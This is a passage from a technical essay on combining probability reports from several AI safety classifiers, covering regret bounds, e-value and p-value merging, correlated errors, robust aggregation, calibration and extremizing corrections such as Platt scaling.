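Neyman and Roughgarden assume that each member is calibrated, but they still let the adversary choose how the members' errors are related. Calibration makes very large losses rare. On a yes/no question, a calibrated member has at most a 0.002 chance of assigning probability 0.001 or less to the outcome that occurs. Under this assumption, their algorithm's expected regret against the best fixed weights for logarithmic pooling grows no faster than √T log T. The result still holds if the members are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates an outcome's probability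 by more than a constant factor.

A second difficulty is that a well-informed member with a tiny weight can cause a large regret. The proof handles this by tracking how much the weights can still grow. Each time such a member causes a large regret, its weight rises and has less room left to grow, which limits how often this can happen. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that no algorithm of the same family with a constant step size can achieve better than √T regret.

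The rate is a poor guide to how soon the learning helps. With the constants in the proof, the bound for three classifiers and a yes/no label is still about 29 per request after a million requests, far more than any plausible loss. The calibration assumption is also doubtful for safety classifiers, because users may search for requests that a classifier misclassifies with high confidence.

Clipping the reports avoids both problems. If the operator clips every report to between 0.001 and 0.999, the pool stays in that range too, and no loss exceeds 6.91. Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem for bounded scores then applies without any assumption about calibration. For three classifiers the bound is about 25√T, or 0.025 per request after a million requests. This bound compares the pool with the best weights for the clipped reports, which may do worse than the best weights for the original reports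 if a classifier's extreme reports are reliable.

### Missing labels, changing members and shared failures

All of these methods need the outcome of each round, but an operator who blocks a request may never find out whether it was harmful. If labels arrive only for requests that the pool allowed, the weights reflect the members' records on those requests alone. Short delays matter less. Vovk and Zhdanov's football and tennis results looked the same when they held the weights fixed during simultaneous matches. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) studies partial feedback in a system that reweights several language models after each response, but its guarantees hold only under ideal conditions.

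An operator can instead pay reviewers to label a random sample of requests, then average the pools from each round of training to get a fixed predictor. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that if new requests come from the same source as the sample, this predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of the best single classifier by at most (ln N)/T, where N is the number of classifiers and T is the number of labels. For eight classifiers and 1,000 labels, the bound is about 0.002 per request.

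The best member may also change over time. If classifier A has fallen 20 behind C in total log loss, its weight is about two billionths of C's. If attackers then learn to fool C, A must make up the full 20 before its weight matches C's. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) bounds the regret against the best member of any chosen stretch of rounds. For bounded losses and K members, the regret over a stretch of length n is of order √(n log(Kn)). This bound is larger than the constant ln K, and the operator must tune the settings to the length of the stretch.

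*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) measures regret against a benchmark based on the best worst-case payoff. It shows that even when the members are calibrated, no method can drive average regret to zero for every sequence of forecasts. The paper's own algorithm relies on the added assumption that each day's forecasts are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

A pool can also have low regret when its forecasts are very poor. Suppose all eight classifiers give a new kind of harmful request a 0.01 probability of being harmful. Every linear or logarithmic pool of them also gives 0.01, and their convex hull contains only that value. Over 100 such requests, each classifier and each pool has a total log loss of about 460, so every pool has zero regret.

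Comparing the pool with recalibrated versions of its members can help with some failures of this kind. Recalibration replaces each value a member reports with the value that best fits the outcomes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) gives a method for competing with the best recalibrated member. The method recalibrates each member separately and then pools the results with an algorithm of the kind described above, and the regrets from the two steps add up. If a classifier reports 0.01 for requests that are harmful one time in ten, recalibration moves that report towards 0.10. But if the classifier also reports 0.01 for thousands of harmless requests, the harmful requests barely change the recalibrated value, because recalibration gives the same value to all requests that received the same report.

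## Proofs about members that share information or errors

Recalibration treats each member separately, so it cannot show whether two members that agree rely on separate evidence. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and two detectors each correctly label 80% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones. If both label a request harmful, each reports a probability of 0.8. If their errors are independent given whether the request is harmful, each label multiplies the odds of harm by 4, and the probability is 0.94, as in the earlier example of two classifiers with independent evidence. If the second detector copies the first, its label adds no information and the probability remains 0.8.

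A rule that uses only the reports gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. The linear and logarithmic pools give 0.8, and the multiplicative pool with exponents of one gives 0.94. The convex hull contains only 0.8, so it excludes the right answer when the detectors are independent.

Other kinds of dependence give different probabilities. If the detectors never mislabel the same harmless request, any request they both flag is harmful. If they always mislabel the same harmless requests but never the same harmful ones, both flag 20% of harmless requests and 60% of harmful ones. The probability that a request they both flag is harmful is then 0.75, which is lower than either detector's report.

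Past requests give the operator some information even without labels, because independent detectors agree on 68% of requests and copies agree on all of them. But an agreement rate of 80% is compatible with correct probabilities of 0.75, 0.875 and 1, depending on which mistakes coincide. The operator needs requests with known outcomes to determine which probability is correct.

### What an average of e-values guarantees

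Some guarantees hold however the members depend on one another. They concern tests of a null hypothesis, the default claim that a test may reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that a request is harmless. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against it.

The standard example is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a detector flags 80% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. A flag is then 0.80/0.16 = 5 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one, and the absence of a flag is 0.20/0.84 = 0.238 times as likely. For a harmless request, the expected value of this ratio is

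0.16 × 5 + 0.84 × 0.238 = 1.

The same cancellation occurs for other likelihood ratios. Multiplying each outcome's ratio by the outcome's probability under the null gives its probability under the alternative, and those probabilities sum to one.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. For e-values E₁, …, E_K and non-negative weights that sum to one,

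expected value of (w₁E₁ + … + w_K E_K) ≤ w₁ + … + w_K = 1,

so a weighted average of e-values is always an e-value. Tests that only accept or reject lack this property, as *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) points out, because the average of an acceptance and a rejection is neither.

A product of e-values needs further conditions to be an e-value. If three detectors of this kind all flag a request, each gives an e-value of 5, so their average is 5 and their product is 125. If the detectors are copies, the product is 125 for 16% of harmless requests. Its expected value under the null is then about 20, so it is not an e-value. In betting terms, averaging divides a stake among three bets. Multiplying puts all the winnings from each bet into the next, which is impossible when one event settles all three bets at once.

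The product is valid if the e-values are independent under the null. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2020) shows that a weaker condition is enough: each e-value must have an expected value of at most one given the earlier results. A series of laboratories that each collect fresh data can meet this condition. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains that it can hold even when each scientist decides whether to run an experiment after seeing the earlier results.

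Markov's inequality turns an e-value into a bound on false alarms. If an e-value reaches c with probability q, those cases alone contribute at least cq to its expected value. The expected value is at most one under the null, so q is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm only when the average of the detectors' e-values reaches 20 will therefore flag at most 5% of harmless requests, however the detectors are related. If the operator applied the same threshold to the product instead, three copies of the detector would raise an alarm on 16% of harmless requests.

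However, the average of the three detectors never exceeds 5, so an alarm set at 20 would never go off. If the operator lowers the threshold to 5, Markov's inequality guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. The actual rate is 16% if the detectors are copies but only 0.4% if they are independent. An operator who knew that they were independent could instead use their product with a threshold of 20. The alarm would then go off on the same requests, with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

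### Why only averages work

Under arbitrary dependence, replacing the average with another rule that treats all members alike gains little. Vovk and Wang proved that if such a rule always turns e-values into an e-value, the arithmetic mean returns at least as much as the rule whenever the rule returns more than one.

The proof constructs a case in which any result larger than the average would be invalid. Suppose a rule returns 6 for three e-values of 5, and all three members return 5 together with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. Each member's value is a valid e-value because its expected value is 1, but the rule's result is invalid because its expected value is at least 6/5. For unequal values such as 9, 5 and 1, the proof assigns them to the members in random order, so each member's value again averages 5.

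Wang later extended the theorem to rules that treat members differently, in *The only admissible way of merging e-values* (2024). For every rule F that is valid under arbitrary dependence, there are non-negative weights w₀, …, w_K that sum to one and satisfy

F(e₁, …, e_K) ≤ w₀ + w₁e₁ + … + w_K e_K

for all possible e-values. The constant w₀ is the weight on a trivial e-value that always equals one. Any valid rule is therefore no better than a weighted average with fixed weights.

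Wang's proof uses the theory of optimal transport. Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, gives a shorter argument:

1. Take any finite set of points (e₁, …, e_K), with probabilities under which every coordinate averages one. These probabilities define a null hypothesis for which every member is a valid e-value, so F must also average at most one.
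2. The lowest concave surface that lies on or above F therefore has a height of at most one at the point (1, …, 1).
3. Because the surface is concave, a plane that has height one at that point lies on or above all of it. F is never negative, so the plane cannot slope downwards as any e-value grows, and its height at the origin cannot be negative. These two facts make all the weights non-negative.

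Clerico's proof also covers rules whose result can fall when an e-value rises, which Wang's excluded, and such rules do no better.

The operator must fix the weights before seeing the e-values. Suppose one of three members, chosen uniformly at random, returns 3 and the others return 0. Each member's e-value has an expected value of one, but an operator who always picks the largest gets 3 every time.

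The theorems also assume that each member's e-value is valid. Averaging protects against unknown dependence between valid e-values, but it does not remove an error that all the members share. Suppose the developers of the three detectors measured the 16% flag rate on old traffic, and new harmless requests trigger a flag 48% of the time. Each ratio then has an expected value of about 2.5 under the null, and so does their average. The bound on false alarms at a threshold of 20 therefore rises from 5% to about 13%.

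A bound on false alarms is also different from a calibrated probability of harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of harm only to about 2%. The theorems on e-values do not establish whether a linear pool of probabilities is calibrated, or whether the operator should answer 0.8 or 0.94 for the two detectors.

### Why p-values are harder to average

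A p-value is a statistic that, under the null hypothesis, falls at or below any level ε with probability at most ε. Small p-values are evidence against the null. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) notes that the mean of several p-values is not necessarily a p-value, although twice the mean always is.

Even with two members, the mean of valid p-values may not be a valid p-value. Suppose the first p-value, U, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the second is 0.1 − U when U is at most 0.1 and U otherwise. Both are valid, but with probability 10% they add up to 0.1. Their mean is then 0.05, so a test that rejects when the mean is at most 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Doubling the mean gives 0.1 in those cases, which equals their probability.

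The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of members, is also valid under any dependence. If three copies all report 0.04, Bonferroni gives 0.12 and twice the mean gives 0.08. Methods that assume independence can reject more often, but Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021) point out in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that such methods test the null hypothesis and independence together. A rejection may mean only that the members depend on one another.

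Converting p-values into e-values makes averaging valid, but it weakens the evidence. One standard conversion divides 0.5 by the square root of p, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value, so converting back gives a p-value of only 0.2. An operator would do better to build e-values directly from the members' likelihood ratios.

### The effective number of members

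When the operator can estimate how strongly the members' errors are correlated, a simple formula shows how much averaging helps. Suppose J members estimate the same quantity. Their errors have mean zero and the same variance s², and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

s²[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J.

Independent errors would give s²/J. The J members are therefore worth as much as

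J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this is their effective number. Ten members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

As the number of members grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so members with a correlation of 0.5 are never worth more than two independent ones, however many there are. The shared error leaves a variance of ρs². Lowering the correlation can therefore help more than adding members. For example, three members with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than 100 with a correlation of 0.5.

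The formula uses the correlation between errors. Two accurate classifiers have highly correlated reports because both are close to the truth, but this does not reduce their effective number. The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. If every member underestimates harm by 0.1, so does the average. A correlation measured on ordinary requests may also underestimate the correlation on requests that an attacker has selected because several classifiers fail on them.

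The effective number can also determine how strongly to weight the members' combined evidence. Suppose each member observes a normally distributed signal whose mean depends on whether the request is harmful. The members are equally informative, their signals have correlation ρ conditional on the truth, and the prior probability of harm is one half. By Bayes' rule, the combined log odds are the sum of the members' log odds divided by 1 + (J − 1)ρ, which equals their average log odds multiplied by the effective number.

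The result is a multiplicative pool in which every exponent is 1/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). The exponents are 1 with no correlation and 1/J with perfect correlation, which gives the logarithmic pool. If ten members all report 0.8, the logarithmic pool also gives 0.8. Treating the members as independent gives odds of over a million to one, while assuming a correlation of 0.5 gives odds of about 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.93.

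### Members that use overlapping information

Members can also differ without making any mistakes, because they use different information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. One coin is drawn at random, and two people estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip of it come up heads and gives a probability of 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the combined probability is 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

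The partial-information model extends this idea to any degree of overlap. It treats all the relevant information as an interval of length one, made up of tiny pieces that count for or against an event. The sum of the pieces in any part of the interval follows a normal distribution, and the event happens if the sum over the whole interval is positive. Each of the J members sees a share δ of the interval, and each pair has a fraction λ of its information in common.

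The model uses probits in place of log odds. A probability's probit is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, so the probit of 0.5 is 0 and that of 0.8 is 0.84. The best forecast from the reports alone averages the members' probits and multiplies by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = J / (1 + (J − 1)λ).

The number γ has the same form as the effective number, with the overlap λ in place of the correlation ρ. If two members each use 30% of the information and both report 0.8, the model gives 0.99 when they share no information, 0.89 when half their information overlaps, and 0.8 when all of it overlaps. The first two values lie outside the hull. Moving a pooled probability further from one half is called extremizing.

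Satopää and colleagues also estimate δ and λ from the reports on a single event. Well-informed members tend to give probabilities far from one half, and members with the same information tend to give similar ones. This makes the model usable without past outcomes, but the estimates depend heavily on its assumptions. Two identical reports of 0.8 would suggest a large overlap, even if they came from independent detectors. An operator who has outcomes for past requests can check the overlap directly.

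### Rules for the worst case

Research on robust aggregation looks for rules that do well even when an adversary chooses how the members' information is related. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, assume that all members start from the same prior and that each reports the correct probability given its own signal. The operator sees only the reports. An ideal observer knows the prior, knows how the signals are related and sees every signal. A rule's excess loss is its expected Brier score minus the ideal observer's, which equals the expected squared distance between their forecasts. (Arieli and colleagues call this regret, but it is neither of the two kinds described earlier.)

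Without any restriction on the signals, no rule can guarantee an excess loss below 0.25. Suppose each of two members receives the result of a different fair coin toss, and the event is that the tosses differ. Each member reports 0.5 either way, although the two results together determine whether the event occurred. The operator's best answer is 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25, while the ideal observer's score is zero. Always answering 0.5, without reading the reports, gives the same guarantee. The same problem arises if a user splits a harmful request between two messages and each classifier receives only one.

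#### Two members with restricted signals

The guarantee improves greatly if two members' signals are independent once the truth is fixed. An operator who knew the prior could then match the ideal observer by multiplying the members' odds and dividing by the prior odds. An operator who doesn't know the prior has to guess it. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two reports as the guess, which gives a worst-case excess loss of 0.0260. A slightly different guess lowers this to 0.0250, and they prove that no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. Simply averaging the reports can give an excess loss of 0.0625, for example when the prior is one half and one member's signal reveals the truth while the other's carries no information.

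The proof of the lower limit compares two situations with the same reports. In the first, the prior is 0.19 and both members report 0.5. Both reports are well above the prior, so the right answer is 0.81. In the second, the prior is 0.81 and both members again report 0.5, so the right answer is 0.19. An operator who does not know which situation applies can do no better than to answer 0.5.

Arieli and colleagues also study two members when one has all of the other's information and more, but the operator does not know which. Their rule is a weighted average of the two reports. If the reports differ by at most 0.4, a report of x has a weight proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), which is larger for reports near 0 or 1. For larger differences, the rule uses the square roots of these weights. For example, it combines reports of 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.21, while the simple average is 0.30. The rule's worst-case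 excess loss is 0.0225, and no rule can guarantee less. Always following the more extreme report has a worst-case excess loss of at least 0.071.

#### More members

Adding members makes the worst case worse if the prior is unknown. Suppose many members each report either 0.25 or 0.75, and their signals are independent given the truth. Three quarters of them report 0.75 if the prior is 0.5 and the event is true, but also if the prior is 0.7 and the event is false, so the same reports support opposite conclusions. Arieli and colleagues extend this construction to a long chain of priors and show that the best possible guarantee returns to 0.25 as the number of members grows. An operator who knows the prior does not have this problem, so a good estimate of how often requests are harmful can help more than adding another classifier.

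*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) allows signals to overlap in more ways, and measures how much of the ideal observer's improvement over the prior a rule achieves. Its condition, projective substitutes, applies to any two groups of members, A and B. Group A predicts what group B would believe if B's members combined their signals. If both groups then learn one more member's signal, A's prediction must not become less accurate on average. The coin tosses violate this condition. The member who saw the first toss can predict perfectly that the other will believe 0.5. If both learn the first toss, the other member knows the answer, and the first can no longer predict that member's belief perfectly.

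If signals satisfy only the weaker condition that each further signal is worth less on average than the one before, there may be no rule that guarantees more than picking a member at random. Neyman and Roughgarden show this with an example from secret sharing, a cryptographic method in which a group can recover a secret only if it has enough members.

Under projective substitutes, the simple average of two members guarantees 70.6% of the possible improvement, compared with 50% for a member chosen at random. If the operator knows the prior, moving the average away from it by a fixed factor raises the guarantee to 76.0%. Both figures are the best possible for two members. For seven members, the guarantees are 24.8% for the average and 31.4% if the prior is known, compared with 14.3% for a member chosen at random.

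A simple case shows why one fixed factor cannot do much better. Suppose the operator knows only that the members' signals are either identical or independent, and must predict the sum of the distinct signals. If the signals are identical, the average is already right. If k members have independent signals, the operator should multiply the average's distance from the prior by k. The best single factor for covering both cases is 2k/(k + 1), which guarantees 4k/(k + 1)² of the possible improvement. For ten members, this factor is 1.8, which is also their effective number at a correlation of 0.5, and it guarantees only 33% of the possible improvement.

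#### Unknown priors and unknown risk levels

Even complete information may leave an event uncertain. For example, an account may be low-risk or high-risk, and either kind may send a harmful request. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) study two members whose signals are independent given the risk level. The operator doesn't know how likely a harmful request is at each level or how common each level is. The paper's rule adds the members' log odds and multiplies the sum by 0.585.

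This rule is a multiplicative pool with both exponents equal to 0.585. They sum to 1.17, so the rule is close to the logarithmic pool, whose exponents sum to 1. It combines two reports of 0.8 into 0.835. Its worst-case excess loss is 0.0255, and Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. In the same setting, the worst-case excess loss is 0.0625 for the simple average and 0.0311 for Arieli and colleagues' average-prior rule.

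| What the operator knows about the two members | Lowest worst-case excess loss achieved | Lower limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One has all the other's information and more | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Signals independent once the truth is fixed | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| Signals independent once an unknown risk level is fixed | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

The 0.0226 in the third row comes from the same log-odds formula with a different multiplier.

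These rules protect an operator who has no useful records. For the two independent detectors, where the prior is known to be one half, 0.835 is much too low. An operator can often estimate the prior without labels, because a calibrated member's reports average to the prior over many requests. If the signals are independent once the truth is fixed, that average is enough to match the ideal observer. But if the signals may depend on each other in any way, Chen and colleagues show that the best guarantee stays at 0.25, even when the operator knows how often each member gives each report.

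## Proofs about calibration before and after pooling

An operator who has labels for past requests can compare a pool's reports with the outcomes instead of having to plan for the worst case. The two independent detectors from the earlier example are each correct on 80% of requests, and each reports 0.8 or 0.2. If half of all requests are harmful, their equal-weight average has the following record.

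| Average of the two reports | Share of requests | Fraction harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 6% |

Each detector is calibrated, but their average is underconfident whenever the detectors agree. The logarithmic pool gives the same three values here, so it is miscalibrated in the same way.

### Why averaging spoils calibration

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a linear pool is uncalibrated whenever all the members with positive weight are calibrated and at least two of them sometimes disagree.

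A short proof for yes/no events uses only averages of squares. Let Y be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, let p be the pool, and let E[…] stand for the average over all requests. Among the requests to which a calibrated member gives probability pᵢ, the average of Y is pᵢ, so E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²]. If the pool were calibrated as well, then

E[p²] = E[pY] = w₁E[p₁Y] + … + wₙE[pₙY] = w₁E[p₁²] + … + wₙE[pₙ²].

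But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless all the numbers are equal, so the two ends of this equation match only if the members always agree.

The gap between the two ends is the members' average squared distance from the pool,

D = w₁E[(p₁ − p)²] + … + wₙE[(pₙ − p)²],

and it also equals E[p(Y − p)]. The pool's average report equals the overall rate of harm, because each member's does. A positive D therefore means that harm tends to be more common than the pool indicates when the pool is high, and less common when the pool is low. The straight line that best predicts Y from p has a slope of 1 + D/(variance of p). For the detectors this is 1 + 0.0288/0.0612 = 1.47, and stretching the distance from 0.5 to 0.8 by 1.47 gives 0.94.

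An uncalibrated average can still have a better Brier score than its members. Each detector scores 0.160, and their average scores 0.131. Replacing the average's three values with the true frequencies lowers the score further, to 0.118.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. It uses the probability that each forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecast, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Averaging several forecasts also averages these probabilities, which lowers their variance. In a simulation with three calibrated forecasters who shared some information and each had some of their own, the variance of these probabilities for the linear pool was 0.066, but the pool still had a better log score than any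 of the three.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) states that weighted averages preserve calibration if the members are independent. The theorem rules this out, whether or not the members are independent. It also undermines Wang's main result, which assumes that the members are calibrated and that their average is the right probability given all their beliefs, because members that sometimes disagree cannot meet both conditions.

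### Extremizing

The usual way to extremize a pool is to multiply the members' average log odds by a factor d. If p is the logarithmic pool, the result is

p̂ = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d).

When both detectors report 0.8, the pooled odds are 4 to 1, but the correct odds are 16 to 1. Since 16 is 4 squared, the pooled log odds should be multiplied by a factor of 2. This raises 0.8 to 0.94, lowers 0.2 to 0.06 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which makes the pool calibrated. If the second detector copies the first, however, 0.8 is already correct, and the same factor makes the pool overconfident. The table gives the Brier scores.

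| Factor | Independent detectors | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| 1.5 | 0.120 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.180 |

Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 achieves most of the possible gain if the detectors are independent, and does less than half the damage if they are copies. An operator who is unsure how much the detectors overlap therefore has a reason to extremize less than independence would justify.

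Even a good extremizing factor makes some forecasts worse. If a request is harmful and its pooled probability of harm is 0.4, a factor of 2 lowers that probability to 0.31, further from the truth. Satopää and colleagues compare the best possible forecast with the average of the members' probits in their model of overlapping information. If the members use different amounts of information, the average needs extremizing more than half the time, but the ideal factor for a single event can take any value, including a negative one.

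Moving away from one half is also the wrong correction when harm is rare. Suppose that one request in ten is harmful and that the two independent detectors allow for this in their reports. A flag now corresponds to a probability of 0.31, and two flags together to 0.64. Doubling the log odds of 0.31 lowers the pool to 0.16, although it should rise. The operator should double the distance from the prior's log odds instead:

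log odds of p̂ = 2 × (average log odds) − (log odds of the prior).

This correctly gives 0.64 when both detectors flag a request, 0.10 when they disagree and 0.007 when neither flags it.

### Logistic regression and the beta transform

The last formula is a case of ordinary recalibration by logistic regression, which machine-learning engineers call Platt scaling:

log odds of p̂ = a × (log odds of p) + b.

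Logistic regression chooses the slope a and the intercept b that minimise log loss on labelled cases. In the example with one harmful request in ten, a is 2 and b is 2.20. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) proves that extremizing is Platt scaling of the logarithmic pool with b set to zero. Temperature scaling, a common correction for neural networks, uses the same formula for a yes/no event, with b set to zero and a set to the reciprocal of the "temperature", as *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) points out. The fitted slope can also be below one, and the correction then makes the pool less extreme.

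Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a different repair, the beta-transformed linear pool:

p̂ = B(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. This function rises from 0 to 1 as the average does, and the two parameters control its shape. Setting both to 1 gives the plain linear pool. As *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, equal values above 1 raise averages over one half and lower those under it. With α = β = 3, the transform is

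p̂ = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵,

which takes the detectors' averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.94, 0.5 and 0.06. Unequal parameters can shift the whole curve. For example, α = 1 and β = 2 give 2p − p², which raises every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The two corrections agree on the detectors' reports but can differ greatly elsewhere. Doubling the log odds turns an average of 0.01 into about 0.0001, while the beta transform with α = β = 3 turns it into about 0.00001. Determining which correction is better there requires labelled cases with averages near 0.01.

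Gneiting and Ranjan estimate the weights together with α and β from training data. In their simulation, the fitted values of α and β were 1.49 and 1.44, which brought the variance back to 0.084 and improved on the linear pool's log score. They also prove that, for continuous forecasts over the same range as the outcomes, some choice of α and β always gives the right variance, which linear pools do not guarantee. An uncalibrated forecast can also have the right variance, so *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) goes too far in inferring that the transformed pool will be calibrated.

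### Members that are not calibrated

Averaging can improve calibration when the members are overconfident. Suppose the two independent detectors report 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, but each is correct on 80% of requests, as before. Their average is 0.94 when both flag a request, 0.5 when they disagree and 0.06 when neither flags it. These values match the frequencies of harm in the first table, so the average is calibrated although neither member is. Its Brier score is 0.118, compared with 0.180 for each detector. Gneiting and Ranjan use this effect to explain why linear pools often do well in practice, where individual forecasts tend to be overconfident.

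If the overconfident detectors are copies of each other, their average is as overconfident as they are. The right factor for scaling the log odds therefore depends on both the detectors' calibration and the dependence between them.

| Reports of each detector | Right factor if independent | Right factor if copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (calibrated) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.94 and 0.06 (overconfident) | 1 | 0.5 |

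An operator who knows only that the detectors are independent cannot tell whether to extremize.

Averaging cannot remove a shared bias. Suppose that J members each report the right probability plus a common bias of −0.1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pool's expected squared distance from the right probability is

0.1² + 0.2²/J.

This is 0.05 for one member, 0.02 for four and 0.0104 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.01, whatever the weights. Labelled cases can reveal the bias, and recalibrating with an intercept can remove much of it if it affects all requests similarly.

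### When the hull contains the right value

For a yes/no event, the convex hull of the members' estimates contains the right probability unless all the estimates are too low or all are too high. If the right probability is 0.30, for example, the hull of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60 contains it, but the hull of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.25 does not.

Adding members helps only if some can err high while others err low. If each member is equally likely to err high or low, independently of the others, three members all err in the same direction 25% of the time, and eight do so 0.8% of the time. If each independently errs low 90% of the time, these figures rise to 73% and 43%. If a shared cause always pushes them in the same direction, adding members never brings the right value into the hull.

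Calibrated members do not guarantee coverage either. For the two independent detectors, the hull contains the right probability only in the 32% of cases where they disagree. When both detectors report 0.8, a group that trades at the hull's prices will sell a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 with probability 0.94, so it loses 0.14 per ticket on average. No Regrets does not prevent this, because neither detector expects a loss under its own probability.

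With three or more outcomes, coverage is harder to achieve. The hull contains the right probability function only if, for every assignment of payoffs to the outcomes, the expected payoff under the right function falls within the range of the members' expected payoffs. Checking each outcome separately is not enough, as Neyman's weather example showed.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, call an ensemble valid if its convex hull contains the right probability function for every input. An operator usually sees only one outcome per input, which is too little to test validity directly, so the paper tests the weaker condition that some weighted average of the members is calibrated. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced a test of this kind that uses the same weights for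 all inputs, while the 2025 test lets the weights vary by input.

The newer test learns the weights on one set of labelled data and applies them to another. It then simulates many sets of labels from the combined forecast and rejects the ensemble if the forecast's calibration error is larger on the real labels than on nearly all the simulated sets. On image classifiers, the result depended heavily on how calibration error was measured.

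A rejection is evidence that the hull misses the right value for some inputs, but an ensemble can meet the weaker condition and still be invalid. The condition holds whenever at least one member is calibrated, because that member can be given all the weight. The two independent detectors therefore meet it, although their hull misses the right value 68% of the time. An operator could make any ensemble meet the condition by adding a classifier that always reports the overall rate of harm.

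### What data a correction needs

A fixed extremizing factor needs no labels, but the operator has to guess how much the members' information overlaps and how well calibrated they are. Fitting the factor requires labelled cases, and Platt scaling also estimates an intercept. The beta-transformed pool has two parameters in addition to the weights. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, is more flexible and can easily overfit a small sample. Harmful cases are usually the scarcest data. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 labelled requests contains only one harmful request on average.

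Operators may want separate corrections for different categories of request, which leaves fewer past outcomes for fitting each one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) therefore blends each category's slope and intercept with those fitted to all the data. The category's own fit gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of past outcomes, so the two fits count equally when n is 50. With 4,974 forecasting questions, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression hardly mattered, as their Brier scores were 0.0757 and 0.0756.

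A correction must also be tested on data that wasn't used to fit it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) leaves out one forecast at a time, but other forecasts for the same question can stay in the training data. The paper warns that its estimates may therefore be too optimistic for new questions. The same could happen with safety classifiers if the test set contains reworded versions of the training requests.

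### Why a correction may fail elsewhere

Alur and colleagues measured how much a calibration correction still helps when it is fitted to a different dataset. They averaged ten forecasts from a language model for each question in a forecasting benchmark, which gave a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.1071 when they fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark, but only to 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different dataset. Isotonic regression lowered the score to 0.1097 and 0.1134 respectively, so it lost most of its benefit when fitted to the different dataset.

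A fixed slope of √3, which required no fitting, did almost as well as the best fitted correction, scoring 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took this number from Neyman and Roughgarden, whose guarantee is for multiplying the average's distance from a known prior, so it does not carry over to log odds. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same slope made the average of several language-model forecasts worse, raising its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made forecasts for a question and its negation less consistent. For example, if a model gives an event 0.7 and its negation 0.4, the two add up to 1.10 before the correction and 1.14 after it.

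The detectors illustrate two ways a good correction can go wrong. The first is a change in the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose the operator fits a slope of 2 and an intercept of zero when half of all requests are harmful, and the rate then falls to one in ten while the detectors keep reporting 0.8 when they flag a request. The corrected pool still gives 0.94 when both detectors flag a request, but the right probability is now 0.64. An operator who knows the new rate can fix this without new labels by setting the intercept to the new rate's log odds, −2.20.

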